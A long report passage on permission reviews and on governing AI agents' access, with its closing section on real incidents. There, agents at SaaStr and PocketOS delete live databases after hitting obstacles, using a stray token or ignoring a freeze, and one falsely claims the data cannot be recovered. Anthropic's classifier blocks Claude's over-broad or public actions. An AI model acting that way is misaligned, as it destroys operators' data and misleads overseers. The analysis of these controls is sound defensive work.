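Baumer and colleagues tested whether a preselected answer changes how people review. They divided the students into three groups of 34. On every line, one group saw no answer selected, one saw "keep" selected, and one saw "revoke" selected. Students could change any answer. The numbers of permissions below are calculated from the paper's averages in the same way as before.

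| Preselected answer | Average time | Excessive permissions revoked (of 80) | Needed permissions revoked (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 60 | 8 |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 59 | 7 |
| Revoke | 21 minutes | 64 | 13 |

Either default saved time, and students who had one rated the task less frustrating. The groups differed significantly in how many permissions they revoked, but not in any of the three measures of quality. A default of "revoke" mostly made students revoke more of everything. The student who revoked all 160 permissions was in that group, and without that student, its averages would be about 64 and 11.

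The "revoke" group's average number of revocations and its balanced accuracy together imply that it removed more excessive permissions than the group without a default. Baumer and colleagues write that it removed fewer, because excessive permissions made up a slightly larger share of what its members kept (22.9% against 21.0%). But each percentage is an average of the students' individual shares, so a few very poor reviews can raise it.

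Preselecting "keep" barely changed the decisions. Baumer and colleagues suggest this is because people already tend to leave existing permissions in place.

Software could choose a different default for each line, for example by preselecting "revoke" where the employee hasn't used the permission for a year. To estimate how much this might help, Baumer and colleagues recombined the students' decisions. Where the default was right on every line, students revoked 80% of the excess permissions and 9% of the needed ones. Where it was wrong on every line, they revoked 74% and 16%. The students clearly thought for themselves to some extent, but each had seen the same default on all 160 lines, so they had no reason to treat it as advice. Managers might stop checking the defaults if the software had been right for three years.

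The ten specialists expected defaults to reduce the workload greatly but to harm the quality of decisions just as much. Four of them objected that preselected answers might not comply with the rules that require reviews. Baumer and colleagues propose preselecting "keep" for harmless permissions, such as utility software, and "revoke" for critical ones, such as access to servers. At the manufacturer, the right to edit bank details would count as critical, so the head of accounts payable would have to deliberately choose to keep it, though a single click is only a small obstacle.

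### Why reviewers in companies revoke so little

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed practitioners for *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014) and identified five challenges in access reviews: scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error, and exceptional cases. The underlying research included a field study of 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49, and Jaferian describes it more fully in *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*. The specialists in Baumer's interviews described the same difficulties ten years later.

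The length of the lists can't by itself explain the careless reviews in the telecoms figures. Reviewers there had 84 lines on average, about half as many as the students, and at the students' pace they would have finished in 12 minutes. Some must have had much longer lists. They also had to repeat the review every quarter. Regulations usually require only one review a year, according to Baumer and colleagues, but some organisations hold four in case too few managers take part. The extra reviews may well make managers less willing to take part in any of them.

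#### Missing information

Unlike the students, the telecoms reviewers did not have a page with all the answers. Two of the company's employees had left during the previous month. Their manager knew and revoked their permissions, but a system administrator responsible for four other permissions kept them because nobody had told the administrator about the departures. More care would not have prevented this mistake, but it would have prevented other wrong approvals, which Groll reports apparently came from haste or from pressing the wrong button.

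In large companies, each person has only a little of this knowledge. Kern describes a financial company with 7,344 users and 662 applications, far more than any manager could understand in detail. Exceptions make the lists even harder to judge. A permission that looks excessive may belong to somebody who is covering for a colleague on leave, or who needs it for a week of training. Sometimes the permission also stays after the colleague returns, when it is no longer needed.

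A reviewer who lacks information can ask someone, guess, or keep the permission. Keeping it takes the least time and causes no complaints. An observer can't tell this apart from rubber-stamping by a reviewer who never read the entry.

#### A preference for leaving things as they are

People also tend to keep what already exists, which psychologists call status-quo bias. In the experiment, students without a default missed 25% of the excessive permissions but wrongly revoked only 10% of the needed ones. Half of the permissions were excessive and no real colleague could complain, so a neutral reviewer should have made both mistakes about equally often. Baumer and colleagues suggest that status-quo bias may explain the difference, since the instructions said that employees already held the permissions. Their data can't rule out other explanations, such as some excessive permissions being harder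 to recognise.

#### Mistakes that others notice

Outside the laboratory, the two mistakes have very different consequences for the reviewer. If a manager revokes a permission that an employee needs, the employee finds out the next morning and knows whom to blame. Keeping an excessive permission usually causes no trouble. If it does cause trouble years later, everyone who approved it in earlier reviews shares the blame, as Baumer and colleagues point out.

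This gives even a careful manager a reason to approve in cases of doubt. Let $p$ be the probability, in the manager's judgement, that a permission is excessive. Let $C_r$ be what a wrong revocation costs the manager personally, and $C_k$ what wrongly keeping a permission costs. Revoking is the better choice for the manager only if

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_k}.$$

Suppose wrongly revoking a permission leads to an hour of complaints and forms for the manager, while wrongly keeping one takes up three minutes of the manager's time on average, because it so rarely causes trouble. To lose the least time, the manager should revoke a permission only when at least 95% sure it isn't needed. For a permission such as editing bank details, the company would want a much lower threshold, because the company bears the loss if someone misuses it.

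By the same formula, the threshold falls from 95% to about 63% if the company suspends a permission for a month before deleting it and lets the manager restore it in five minutes. This takes less effort than trying to make managers worry more about fraud, and it applies to every line on the list. It does not suit a permission that someone needs urgently once a year, because nobody would miss it during the month of suspension.

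#### Managers who don't take part

Some managers skip access reviews entirely. Mudzunga interviewed eleven managers at the South African bank about why colleagues failed to complete their reviews. The bank had run training and workshops, and its security policy required a review at least once a year. The reasons they gave included fear of making an error, software that seemed hard to use, and the impression that reviews had no value and that skipping them had no consequences.

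Eleven interviews at one bank can't show how common each reason is. The interviewers also asked why managers in general resist reviews, so the answers are partly guesses about other people. Still, the fear of error fits the unequal consequences described above. The belief that skipping a review has no consequences is odd, because the bank automatically removes access when a review expires. Managers may not have known about the rule, or somebody may usually have restored the access quickly.

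Pressure can get reviews finished without making them better. One of Baumer's specialists said they told a reviewer's boss if the work wasn't done within 14 days. Another required a written reason for each approval, and one user typed question marks into every field. A third said some colleagues filter the reminder emails into a folder they never open.

### What improves a review

Better software has so far sped up reviews more consistently than it has improved their accuracy. Jaferian and colleagues designed an interface called AuthzMap, based on the idea that reviewers need to see a user's job, current access and access history together. They compared it with two commercial products in a test with 340 participants (Jaferian's thesis gives the number as 430). AuthzMap made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one task and reduced it in another. The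 default answers in Baumer's experiment also saved time, with no clear change in quality.

Saving time is still useful if managers use it on the difficult lines. The ten specialists thought grouping related lines was promising, and it was one of the few ideas they expected to help with all five of Jaferian's challenges. For example, a reviewer could revoke all the access of a person who has left in a single decision. That would have prevented the mistake at the telecoms company, where a manager and an administrator each decided on part of the same two people's access. The support for grouping is still only expert opinion, because no experiment has tested it the way Baumer and colleagues tested defaults.

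Baumer and colleagues also suggest reviewing only permissions that are new or have changed since the last campaign. This could greatly shorten the lists, but it has a serious weakness: most permissions become excessive because the person's job changes while the permission stays the same. The trainee's Photoshop licence, for example, would never appear on the list. The list should therefore also include all the permissions of anyone who has changed job, team or manager, and the company should still run a full review occasionally.

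Companies also need a way to identify poor reviews, and the time a reviewer takes is a rough guide. Across all the students, those who took longer did no better, but the six who finished within six minutes had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%. The department's permissions started at 87.2%, so on average these six made them worse. With only six people, though, one or two extreme cases could account for most of the drop.

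Asking reviewers how well they did may be more informative. The students' ratings of their own performance had a correlation of 0.61 with their balanced accuracy, and Baumer and colleagues recommend the question as an easy way to estimate quality. But the students had nothing to lose by being honest, whereas a manager who expects a poor rating to lead to a second round of reviewing has a reason to give a good one.

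The planted permissions described earlier would avoid that problem, because they don't depend on what reviewers say about themselves.

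## Reviewing agents that are many, fast and short-lived

Planted permissions show whether a reviewer reads the list, but not whether the list is complete. For employees, a company can check the list against its payroll. It has no equivalent record of agents, because an employee can set up an agent in minutes without telling anyone, and agents can start other agents.

### Finding the agents

The identity team can begin by exporting existing records of the accounts developers registered for agents, the connections users approved through OAuth, and the agents staff built on the company's own platforms. For each agent, the team then records its purpose, owner and credentials, and the tools it can call.

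Agents on employees' own computers are harder to find because they often run under the employee's login. NIST notes that these agents are difficult to keep in a central registry. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, an open-source program that checks Windows computers for agents every hour.

They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent, because a program that downloads and installs ordinary software also contacts a remote service and runs commands. Agent Detector therefore checks which service a program contacts against a catalogue of 184 entries for model services. It combines this with the program's settings, the software installed on the computer and Windows's own record of what has run.

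Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one computer with 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs, running each five times. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every harmless program built to behave like an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these and found each agent in most runs. The test is too small to show how many agents Agent Detector would find in a real company.

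Any such scan can miss an agent that isn't active at the time. An agent that worked on and off appeared in about one scan in three. If scans are independent, eight hourly scans in a working day would have about a 96% chance of finding it ($1 - (2/3)^8$). But an agent that runs once for ten minutes has a one in six chance of running during an hourly scan. Agent Detector also missed agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment within Windows, and it can't detect agents that run in the cloud.

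Agent Detector shows the computer's user a notice and records that the user acknowledged it, but it doesn't block anything. The record gives the identity team a person to ask about the agent, who is often also a suitable owner for it.

### What the counts measure

Vendor data that Canale and Soulis cite suggests many agent tools are missing from company inventories. In nearly 10,000 developer environments, 50.8% of developers had installed at least one Model Context Protocol server, a small program that gives agents tools. The same vendor reports that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI software. Developers probably install more of these servers than other staff, so the figures don't represent a typical office.

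The largest public count is of agent tools, not of agents or their identities. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 by monitoring public server repositories. The number of agents can't be inferred from this figure, because one agent can use dozens of tools, thousands of agents can use the same tool, and some published tools may have no users. The count also leaves out tools that companies build privately.

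Stein's data is more useful for showing how quickly an agent's abilities can grow. The 3,854 servers with download figures average 11 tools each, so connecting one server can add 11 lines to a review. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

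Companies that sell identity software also publish ratios of non-human identities to employees, and they benefit when the ratio is alarming. Such a ratio is a poor measure of how many agents there are, because it can include every key, token and service account. The manufacturer's invoice agent might count as three identities because it has an account, a signing key and a refresh token. If it starts a sub-agent for each of 40 attachments a day and the sub-agents all use its account, they add nothing to the count.

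A company therefore needs to decide what to count. Accounts and credentials are the right units for reviewing permissions, while the number of runs measures how much work the agents do. The program or template the agents start from is probably the best unit for deciding who is responsible for them.

### What official rules require

The card industry has one of the more specific rules on reviewing software accounts. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires organisations that handle payment card data to review user accounts at least every six months. They choose how often to review application and system accounts, but must justify the frequency in a written risk analysis. The rule for application and system accounts became mandatory after 31 March 2025.

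The review must confirm that each account's access still suits its function, and somebody must correct any access that doesn't. Management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. An assessor then examines the records, interviews staff and checks the review dates against the risk analysis. These steps can show that a review happened on time, but they don't measure how many excessive permissions the reviewers missed.

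The Council's later guidance, *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments*, confirms that the standard applies to AI systems. It recommends giving each system its own credentials, which staff can easily track and revoke, and making one person responsible for the system's actions. It doesn't specify whether an agent's account is a user account or a system account, though an agent with its own account would most naturally count as an application. An agent that borrows an employee's login doesn't appear in the review, because the reviewer sees only the employee.

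NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST (2026) asked the public how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues received over 600 formal responses. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, replaces the paper's "AI"), offers a summary of the responses and still invites comments.

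NIST has recommended that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it, but that link is often missing. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three.

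### How long a full review takes

Suppose a large company has found 2,000 agents, each with 25 permissions. Reviewing them all requires

$$2{,}000 \times 25 = 50{,}000$$

decisions. The time this takes depends on how carefully people make each one.

| Time per decision | One review | Four reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8.25 seconds | 115 hours | 458 hours |
| 1 minute | 833 hours | 3,333 hours |
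| 5 minutes | 4,170 hours | 16,700 hours |

The first row uses the average pace of the students in Baumer's experiment, who had every answer on a single page. The five-minute figure is an assumption that would give a reviewer time to read the agent's purpose, check when it last used the permission and occasionally ask a colleague. At that pace, quarterly reviews would occupy about ten people full time.

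The company would probably divide the work among the agents' owners. With 50 owners, each would have 40 agents and 1,000 lines to review. The review would take each owner a little over two hours at the students' pace, or about two working weeks at five minutes per line. Few owners would spend two weeks on this every quarter, so most would work much closer to the students' pace.

Owners working that fast could remove more needed permissions than excessive ones. If 10% of the permissions were excessive and the owners performed as well as the students, they would remove about 3,800 of the 5,000 excessive permissions, but also about 5,400 that agents need, an average of almost three per agent.

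### Agents that start and finish between reviews

Because a review works from a snapshot, it can miss an agent entirely. If an agent exists for a time $\ell$ and the company takes an export every $T$, the chance that an export includes the agent is

$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{\ell}{T}\right).$$

A quarter has about 90 days, or 2,160 hours, so an agent that exists for one hour has about a 1 in 2,160 chance of appearing in a quarterly export.

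| Agent's lifetime | Quarterly export | Daily export | Hourly export |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.008% | 0.7% | 17% |
| 1 hour | 0.05% | 4% | 100% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 33% | 100% |
| 7 days | 8% | 100% | 100% |

If the company starts 10,000 one-hour agents in a quarter, the export lists about five of them. The others could still do harm, since each can make 3,600 calls in its hour at one call a second.

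More frequent exports help, but recording each agent when it starts is better. The program that creates the agent can record its template, owner, task and permissions. This record includes every agent the program creates, however briefly it runs. It misses agents that employees start some other way, so scans of employees' computers remain useful.

The opposite problem arises when an agent ends but its account remains. If nobody deletes the accounts of those 10,000 agents, the next export contains 10,000 unused accounts. NIST points out that developers don't always give short-lived agents equally short-lived credentials, and warns that an agent may find such leftover credentials and use them to gain more access. The program that starts a temporary agent should therefore also delete that agent's account.

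### How long an unneeded permission lasts

Long-lived agents do appear in the quarterly export, but often long after they stopped needing a permission. If that need is equally likely to end on any day of the quarter, the agent keeps the permission for 45 days on average before the next export. An agent that makes one call a second could use it 3.9 million times in that time.

The 45 days assume that reviewers catch every unneeded permission and that administrators remove it immediately. Let $d$ be the chance that a review catches it. On average, $(1-d)/d$ reviews miss the permission before one catches it, and each miss adds another interval $T$. The average delay is therefore

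$$\frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-d}{d} = T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

With quarterly reviews, the delay is about 73 days if reviewers catch 76% of unneeded permissions, as the students did, and 315 days if they catch 25%. The formula assumes that a permission missed in one review is as likely as any other to be caught in the next. But a reviewer who lacked the information in March will probably still lack it in June, so the real delay could be longer.

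Reviewing monthly instead of quarterly would reduce the best-case average delay from 45 days to 15, but at five minutes per decision it would take 50,000 hours a year instead of 16,700. It might also tire the reviewers and so lower $d$. Moving from quarterly reviews that catch 76% to monthly reviews that catch 25% would lengthen the average delay from 73 days to 105.

### Ways to reduce the work

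Companies can review fewer things, or let software remove access without a review. The table compares several methods for the same 2,000 agents. It assumes that the agents follow 40 templates, that four templates change each quarter, and that a model doing reviews refers a tenth of the lines to a person.

| Method | Decisions per quarter | Hours at five minutes each | How long unneeded access lasts |
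|---|---|---|---|
| Review every agent | 50,000 | 4,170 | 45 days on average |
| Review every template | 1,000 | 83 | 45 days on average |
| End each agent after 30 days unless its owner renews it | 6,000 | 500 | 15 days on average, if the owner doesn't renew |
| Remove permissions unused for 90 days | None | None | 90 days after the last use |
| Review a template when it changes | 100 | 8 | A few days, if the need ended with a change |
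| Let a model sort the lines first | 5,000 | 417 | 45 days on average |

These delays also assume correct decisions and immediate removal.

#### Reviewing templates

A template lists the permissions, tools and limits that every agent of one type receives. Forty templates with 25 permissions each require 1,000 decisions, which take about 83 hours at five minutes each. Half an hour per decision would give reviewers enough time to read the logs, talk to the people who use the agents and try removing the permission in a test system, and the full review would still take only 500 hours.

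The saving depends on the agents matching their templates, so software should compare each agent's permissions with its template every day and remove any extra ones or send them to a person for review. If 40 of the 2,000 agents had one extra permission each, reviewing those 40 permissions would add less than four hours.

Templates also spread mistakes, so with 50 agents per template, one wrong approval gives all 50 an excessive permission. A template can also become too broad if each team that uses it asks for one more permission, because every agent receives all of them. Reviewers should check how many of the 50 agents use each permission. If only two do, those two probably need their own template.

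The PCI Security Standards Council accepts a practice similar to template approval for AI systems that install software updates. It expects a responsible person to authorise these systems, either together or individually, depending on the risk. An agent that releases payments probably deserves its own review, while 50 agents that summarise meeting notes can be approved together.

#### Making access expire

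In an ordinary review, an excessive permission can remain in place because nobody responds. If permissions expire by default, access ends unless somebody renews it. An agent that remains eligible can keep requesting short-lived tokens, so its eligibility has to expire, not just the tokens.

Expiry works best for whole agents. The owner of 40 agents would answer 40 questions a month, compared with 1,000 if every permission had its own expiry date. An agent whose owner has left or forgotten about it would stop within 30 days. But renewing a useful agent also renews any excessive permissions it has, so the company still needs to review the agent's template.

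Owners may renew everything without thinking, especially after an expiry has interrupted their work. Software that renews access automatically whenever the agent is active would make this worse, since an unnecessary agent can be very active. A better renewal request states what the agent did in the past month, what it cost and who used its results. It should arrive at least a week before the deadline, so that supplier payments don't stop because the owner is on holiday.

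#### Removing unused permissions

Software can remove permissions that don't appear in recent logs, but this risks removing necessary ones that are rarely used. For people, the card standard similarly requires organisations to remove or disable inactive user accounts within 90 days.

Removing permissions after 90 days without use requires no decisions, but the 90-day delay is twice the average delay of a perfect quarterly review. This method also works less well for agents than for fixed scripts, because an agent may try several routes to a goal, as NIST describes, and each permission it uses along the way then remains for another 90 days.

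#### Reviewing after a change

The PCI Security Standards Council advises organisations to check a person's access again when their responsibilities change. This should be easier to do for agents, because an agent's instructions, tool list and model are usually recorded in files, whereas a manager can give an employee new duties without recording them anywhere. A change to any of these files, or a change of owner, can start a review automatically.

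A change of model calls for a review even if the permissions stay the same, because the new model may use them differently. So does a new version of an outside tool, because the tool can gain functions without changing its name. If four templates change in a quarter, reviewing all their permissions takes about eight hours.

An agent's need for access can end without any change to the agent. For example, the manufacturer might close a warehouse and leave the invoice agent with access to that warehouse's delivery records. None of the agent's files would change, so the company still needs an occasional full review of the templates.

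### Letting a model recommend decisions

A language model could read all 50,000 lines and suggest which permissions to revoke. The closest tests of this used other kinds of access decisions, and their results depend on whether a written rule determines the right answer.

*LLMAC* (2026) tested a model that applies access policies and explains which conditions led to each answer. It was right 98.5% of the time. The best conventional rule-based method was right 58.5% of the time on the same test, apparently because many of the decisions depended on context that fixed rules couldn't express. If the model had the same accuracy on 50,000 review lines, it would still get 750 wrong.

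Access reviewers often have no written rule to apply, so they have to judge what an agent needs. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues studied this kind of judgement using phone apps in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025). They collected 14,682 decisions from phone users about whether an app should have access to things such as their location or photos. In some tasks, participants also saw what the user was doing when the request appeared. Each participant wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences, which the researchers gave to one version of the LLM.

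The models agreed with the majority of participants on up to 86% of the tasks, but with some individuals on as few as 27%. When participants who disagreed with the model saw its decision and reasons, they preferred its decision to their own original choice 49% of the time. Taking this feedback into account, Groschupp and colleagues estimated that the model succeeded in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of task.

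Following a user's preferences closely sometimes made decisions less safe, because people tend to allow too much. The same could happen if a model learned from an agent owner's past approvals. If the owner had kept every permission for three years, the model would learn to keep every permission too. The model should instead compare each permission with a written statement of the agent's purpose, preferably one the owner wrote before seeing the list of permissions.

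The phone study also excluded attempts to trick the model. In a company, a developer or an attacker might write in an agent's description that it "requires payroll access at all times". The model should therefore get its facts from the permission system and the logs, and treat descriptions as claims to check.

A model can also indicate how confident it is in each decision, so that people review only the doubtful lines. If a tenth of the lines were doubtful, the work would fall from 4,170 hours to 417. But the model could be confidently wrong about some of the other 45,000, so somebody should check a random sample of those and plant some excessive permissions among them. If 300 sampled "keep" decisions contain no errors, the true error rate for such decisions is probably below 1%.

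The PCI Security Standards Council advises against letting AI systems give management-level approval, because they can't accept responsibility, but it allows them to provide input to a decision. Its standard also requires management to acknowledge that access remains appropriate, so a model can prepare the review but a person has to sign it. The signature adds little protection if the person reads only the model's summary.

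### Finding wrong approvals afterwards

A company can also use statistics to find bad decisions after a review. Groll and colleagues look for approvals that other reviewers would probably have refused. They adapted a technique for checking the work of large groups of people who label data, such as volunteers who classify pictures of galaxies.

Only one reviewer decides on each permission, so there is no majority to compare that decision with. The method therefore trains a small model on each reviewer's decisions to learn which attributes of employees and permissions, such as department or application, lead that reviewer to keep or revoke access. For each permission that a reviewer kept, the method then takes a majority vote among the predictions of all the other reviewers' models.

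The first version hardly worked. Almost all the decisions in the data were approvals, so a model trained on the marketing department's permissions would usually vote to keep a software developer's permission too. Models trained on only a few decisions made this worse. Groll and colleagues solved the problem by giving more weight to models trained on more relevant decisions.

Let $e_{d,b}$ be the experience of model $b$ with cases like decision $d$, based on how many attributes they share. If $B$ contains the models of all the other reviewers and $B^+$ those that vote to keep, the quality score of an approval is

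$$q_d = \frac{\sum_{b \in B^+} e_{d,b}}{\sum_{b \in B} e_{d,b}}.$$

The method flags the approval if $q_d$ falls below a chosen threshold. Suppose an owner lets an invoice agent keep access to the payroll. The models of two other finance owners, with weights of 0.9 and 0.8, vote to revoke it. Four models from unrelated departments, with weights of 0.1 each, vote to keep it. Without weights, 67% of the votes favour keeping it, but the weighted score is $0.4/2.1$, or 19%. This is below a threshold of 60%, so the method would flag the approval.

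Groll and colleagues used the same threshold in the test described earlier, which covered 36,181 lines from one application. Specialists confirmed that 30 of the 33 flagged approvals were wrong. A higher threshold would have flagged more approvals, probably with a larger share of false alarms.

Nobody knows how many wrong approvals the method missed, because the specialists didn't check the rest. If 1% of the 34,744 approvals were wrong, the method found about 9% of them. If 5% were wrong, it found less than 2%.

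The method is also better at finding unusual mistakes than common ones. If every owner of a finance agent keeps an unnecessary right to export the supplier register, their models will all vote to keep it. Reviewing by template would give the method very little data, since 40 templates produce only 1,000 decisions. The method suits a company that still reviews its agents individually and has many reviewers who judge similar cases.

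### Agents that nobody owns or needs

Automatic removal can leave an unnecessary agent running for years. Suppose an agent compiles a sales report every Monday, but the manager who read it has moved to another job. The agent uses all its permissions, matches its template and hasn't changed. Its owner renews it because it works, so somebody has to ask whether anyone still reads the report.

Software can compare the list of agent owners with personnel records and flag an agent as soon as its owner leaves. Finding a new owner takes more work, because that person must understand what the agent does and have the authority to change it. If the head of accounts payable left the manufacturer, the IT department could easily take over the invoice agent's account, but it couldn't judge whether the agent still needed to edit bank details.

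A yearly review should therefore start with the agents themselves. The reviewer asks what each one is for, who would notice if it stopped, and whether a simpler program could do the job. At five minutes per agent, this takes about 167 hours a year for 2,000 agents. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unofficial systems that companies discovered and then phased out, replaced, or kept under the management of the IT department or a business unit. A company that discovers an unregistered agent has the same choices.

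Removing agents also affects how fast their number grows. Canale and Soulis model how agents create scripts and tools that can themselves become agents. In a simplified version, let $b$ be the number of new agents that each existing agent leads to per quarter, and $r$ the share of agents that the company retires. The number of agents changes according to

$$N_{t+1} = N_t\,(1 + b - r).$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $r = 0.1$, 2,000 agents become about 4,150 in a year. If the company retires 30% per quarter instead, the number stays at 2,000. These rates are invented, and Canale and Soulis present their model as an argument, not a measurement. But Stein found that the share of new tool servers written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, so agents are already helping to build the tools that other agents use.

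When nobody knows whether an agent is still useful, the company can suspend it for a few weeks and see whether anyone complains, as it might with a permission that may no longer be needed. Suspending the invoice agent without warning is risky, because the first complaint might come from a supplier whose payment is late. Somebody in accounts should know about the suspension and be ready to pay invoices by hand.

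## What real incidents show about these controls

In several incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents damaged live systems while trying to do their jobs. In others, thieves used credentials that companies had issued to agents. An approval prompt can stop an agent's mistake, but a thief who has copied the agent's credential can bypass the prompt by contacting the service directly.

### A live database and a code freeze

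In July 2025 SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, whose customers create software by describing it. The agent could change the app's only database, which the team hadn't realised was shared between testing and live use. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent ran queries that returned nothing and then deleted the database. By SaaStr's account, the team had told it eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. The database held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) also reported that the deletion happened during a freeze.

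The agent then wrote that recovery was impossible. This was false, and the company got its data back, but SaaStr might have given up if it had believed the agent.

The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent kept all its permissions. A just-in-time scheme that issued no grants during the freeze would have enforced it. At other times, a smaller permission set would have been hard to write because the agent needed to change the database to do its work. No list of permissions could let it change test data while protecting live data in the same place. Replit therefore had to separate the data, and it now gives each app two databases and restricts the agent to the development one by default. It also announced a planning-only mode, though SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze.

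A periodic review would almost certainly have missed the problem. The project was nine days old, so it had about a 10% chance of appearing in a quarterly export. Even if it had, the reviewer would have seen an agent with the database access its work required.

### A forgotten token at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor, was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token that allowed this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove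 web domains, but the token also let the agent delete the volume that held the live data.

The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to have removed every backup except one that was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers can limit tokens to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists concern which resources a token reaches, not which operations it allows. PocketOS needed a token that could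 only change the live app's domains. Any token for that job has to reach the live project, so even a project token might have been able to delete the volume.

An expiry date would have been a simpler control. Changing a domain takes minutes, so a just-in-time token issued for that task would have expired before the agent found it.

An approval prompt might not have helped. The command included the word "volumeDelete" but identified the volume only by a string of characters, so a user who thought the agent was working on the test copy could easily have approved it. A review of the agent's permissions wouldn't have listed the token, because nobody had given it to the agent. A review of all Railway tokens could have found it, provided it showed what the token could do and not just why PocketOS had created it.

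Railway responded by making deletion reversible. Deletions made through its website already had a 48-hour delay, but those made by a program took effect immediately. Now both have the delay. A deletion can be stopped whether the request came from an agent, a thief or an engineer who made a mistake, as long as somebody notices within two days.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had broken its rules. An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, although Crane treats this one as a confession. But Crane reports that the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's documentation and PocketOS's settings, so instructions against destructive actions were in place and did not prevent the deletion.

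At both SaaStr and PocketOS, the agent did something drastic after running into an obstacle, much as models in the tool-choice tests turned to powerful tools after an ordinary one failed. Each permission a company removes under least privilege can become another obstacle, and an agent that can search files may look for a way around it. For example, if the payment system rejected the invoice agent's token, the agent might find the treasurer's token in an old settings file. A company that narrows an agent's permissions should therefore also remove stray credentials from every place the agent can read.

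### Three actions stopped at Anthropic

Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that the auto mode classifier stopped inside the company.

In one incident, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier noticed that the role didn't match the request. Claude could grant only the roles its account had the right to grant, so the company could have stopped this without relying on any model's judgement by limiting that account to a few read-only roles. Separation of duties would also have worked, if a second party had to confirm each new administrator.

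If the classifier had missed it, the role would have become an excessive permission for a later review to find. An agent that manages access can therefore create work for reviewers faster than they can finish it.

In another case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Blocking the site would have prevented this but might also have kept programmers from legitimate work there. A rule that checks whether the destination is public is more precise, and Anthropic has since added such a check to the classifier.

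The third action was much larger. In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together on a computer cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A cap on how many pods one session can affect would have limited the damage even if the classifier had approved the command.

In each case, Claude then found a safer method or asked the user. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the classifier and doesn't report how many harmful actions the classifier missed during staff use over the same period. The examples are still useful because companies rarely describe harm that a control prevented.

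### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Many customers gave it an OAuth token to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. In August, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that they then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys.

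Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of the theft of its Salesforce data. The thief first logged in on 12 August and spent several days finding out what Salesforce held, how many records there were, and how many requests the service allowed. On 17 August the thief exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. Customers had pasted credentials into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

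The chat agent did nothing wrong, so better instructions, a better model or an approval prompt in its own software would have made no difference. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss, since an agent that passes on messages from website visitors probably doesn't need to export every support case at once. A cap on exports would also have helped, but only if it was based on the agent's normal use, because the thief had already checked Salesforce's general limits.

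Short-lived access tokens would have added little protection if the thieves also had the refresh tokens. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its outside services weekly. If the thieves took the tokens by June, weekly replacement would have made those copies useless by August, unless the thieves could still get into where Salesloft stored the new ones.

#### The same theft with different defences

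The thieves also tried a stolen Drift token at Okta, a company that sells identity software, but failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) attributes this to a rule that Salesforce should accept the token only from approved network addresses. The same group tried the same kind of token against many companies in the same month, so this is about as close to a controlled comparison as real incidents offer. Okta may have differed from the other companies in other ways, but it found the failed attempts in its logs, which is good evidence that the rule stopped them.

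Few companies do this. CyberScoop reports that setting up such restrictions is laborious and requires information from every vendor involved. The restriction also doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, because the agent sends its requests from an approved address. It wouldn't have protected PocketOS if the agent was running on a computer with an approved address.

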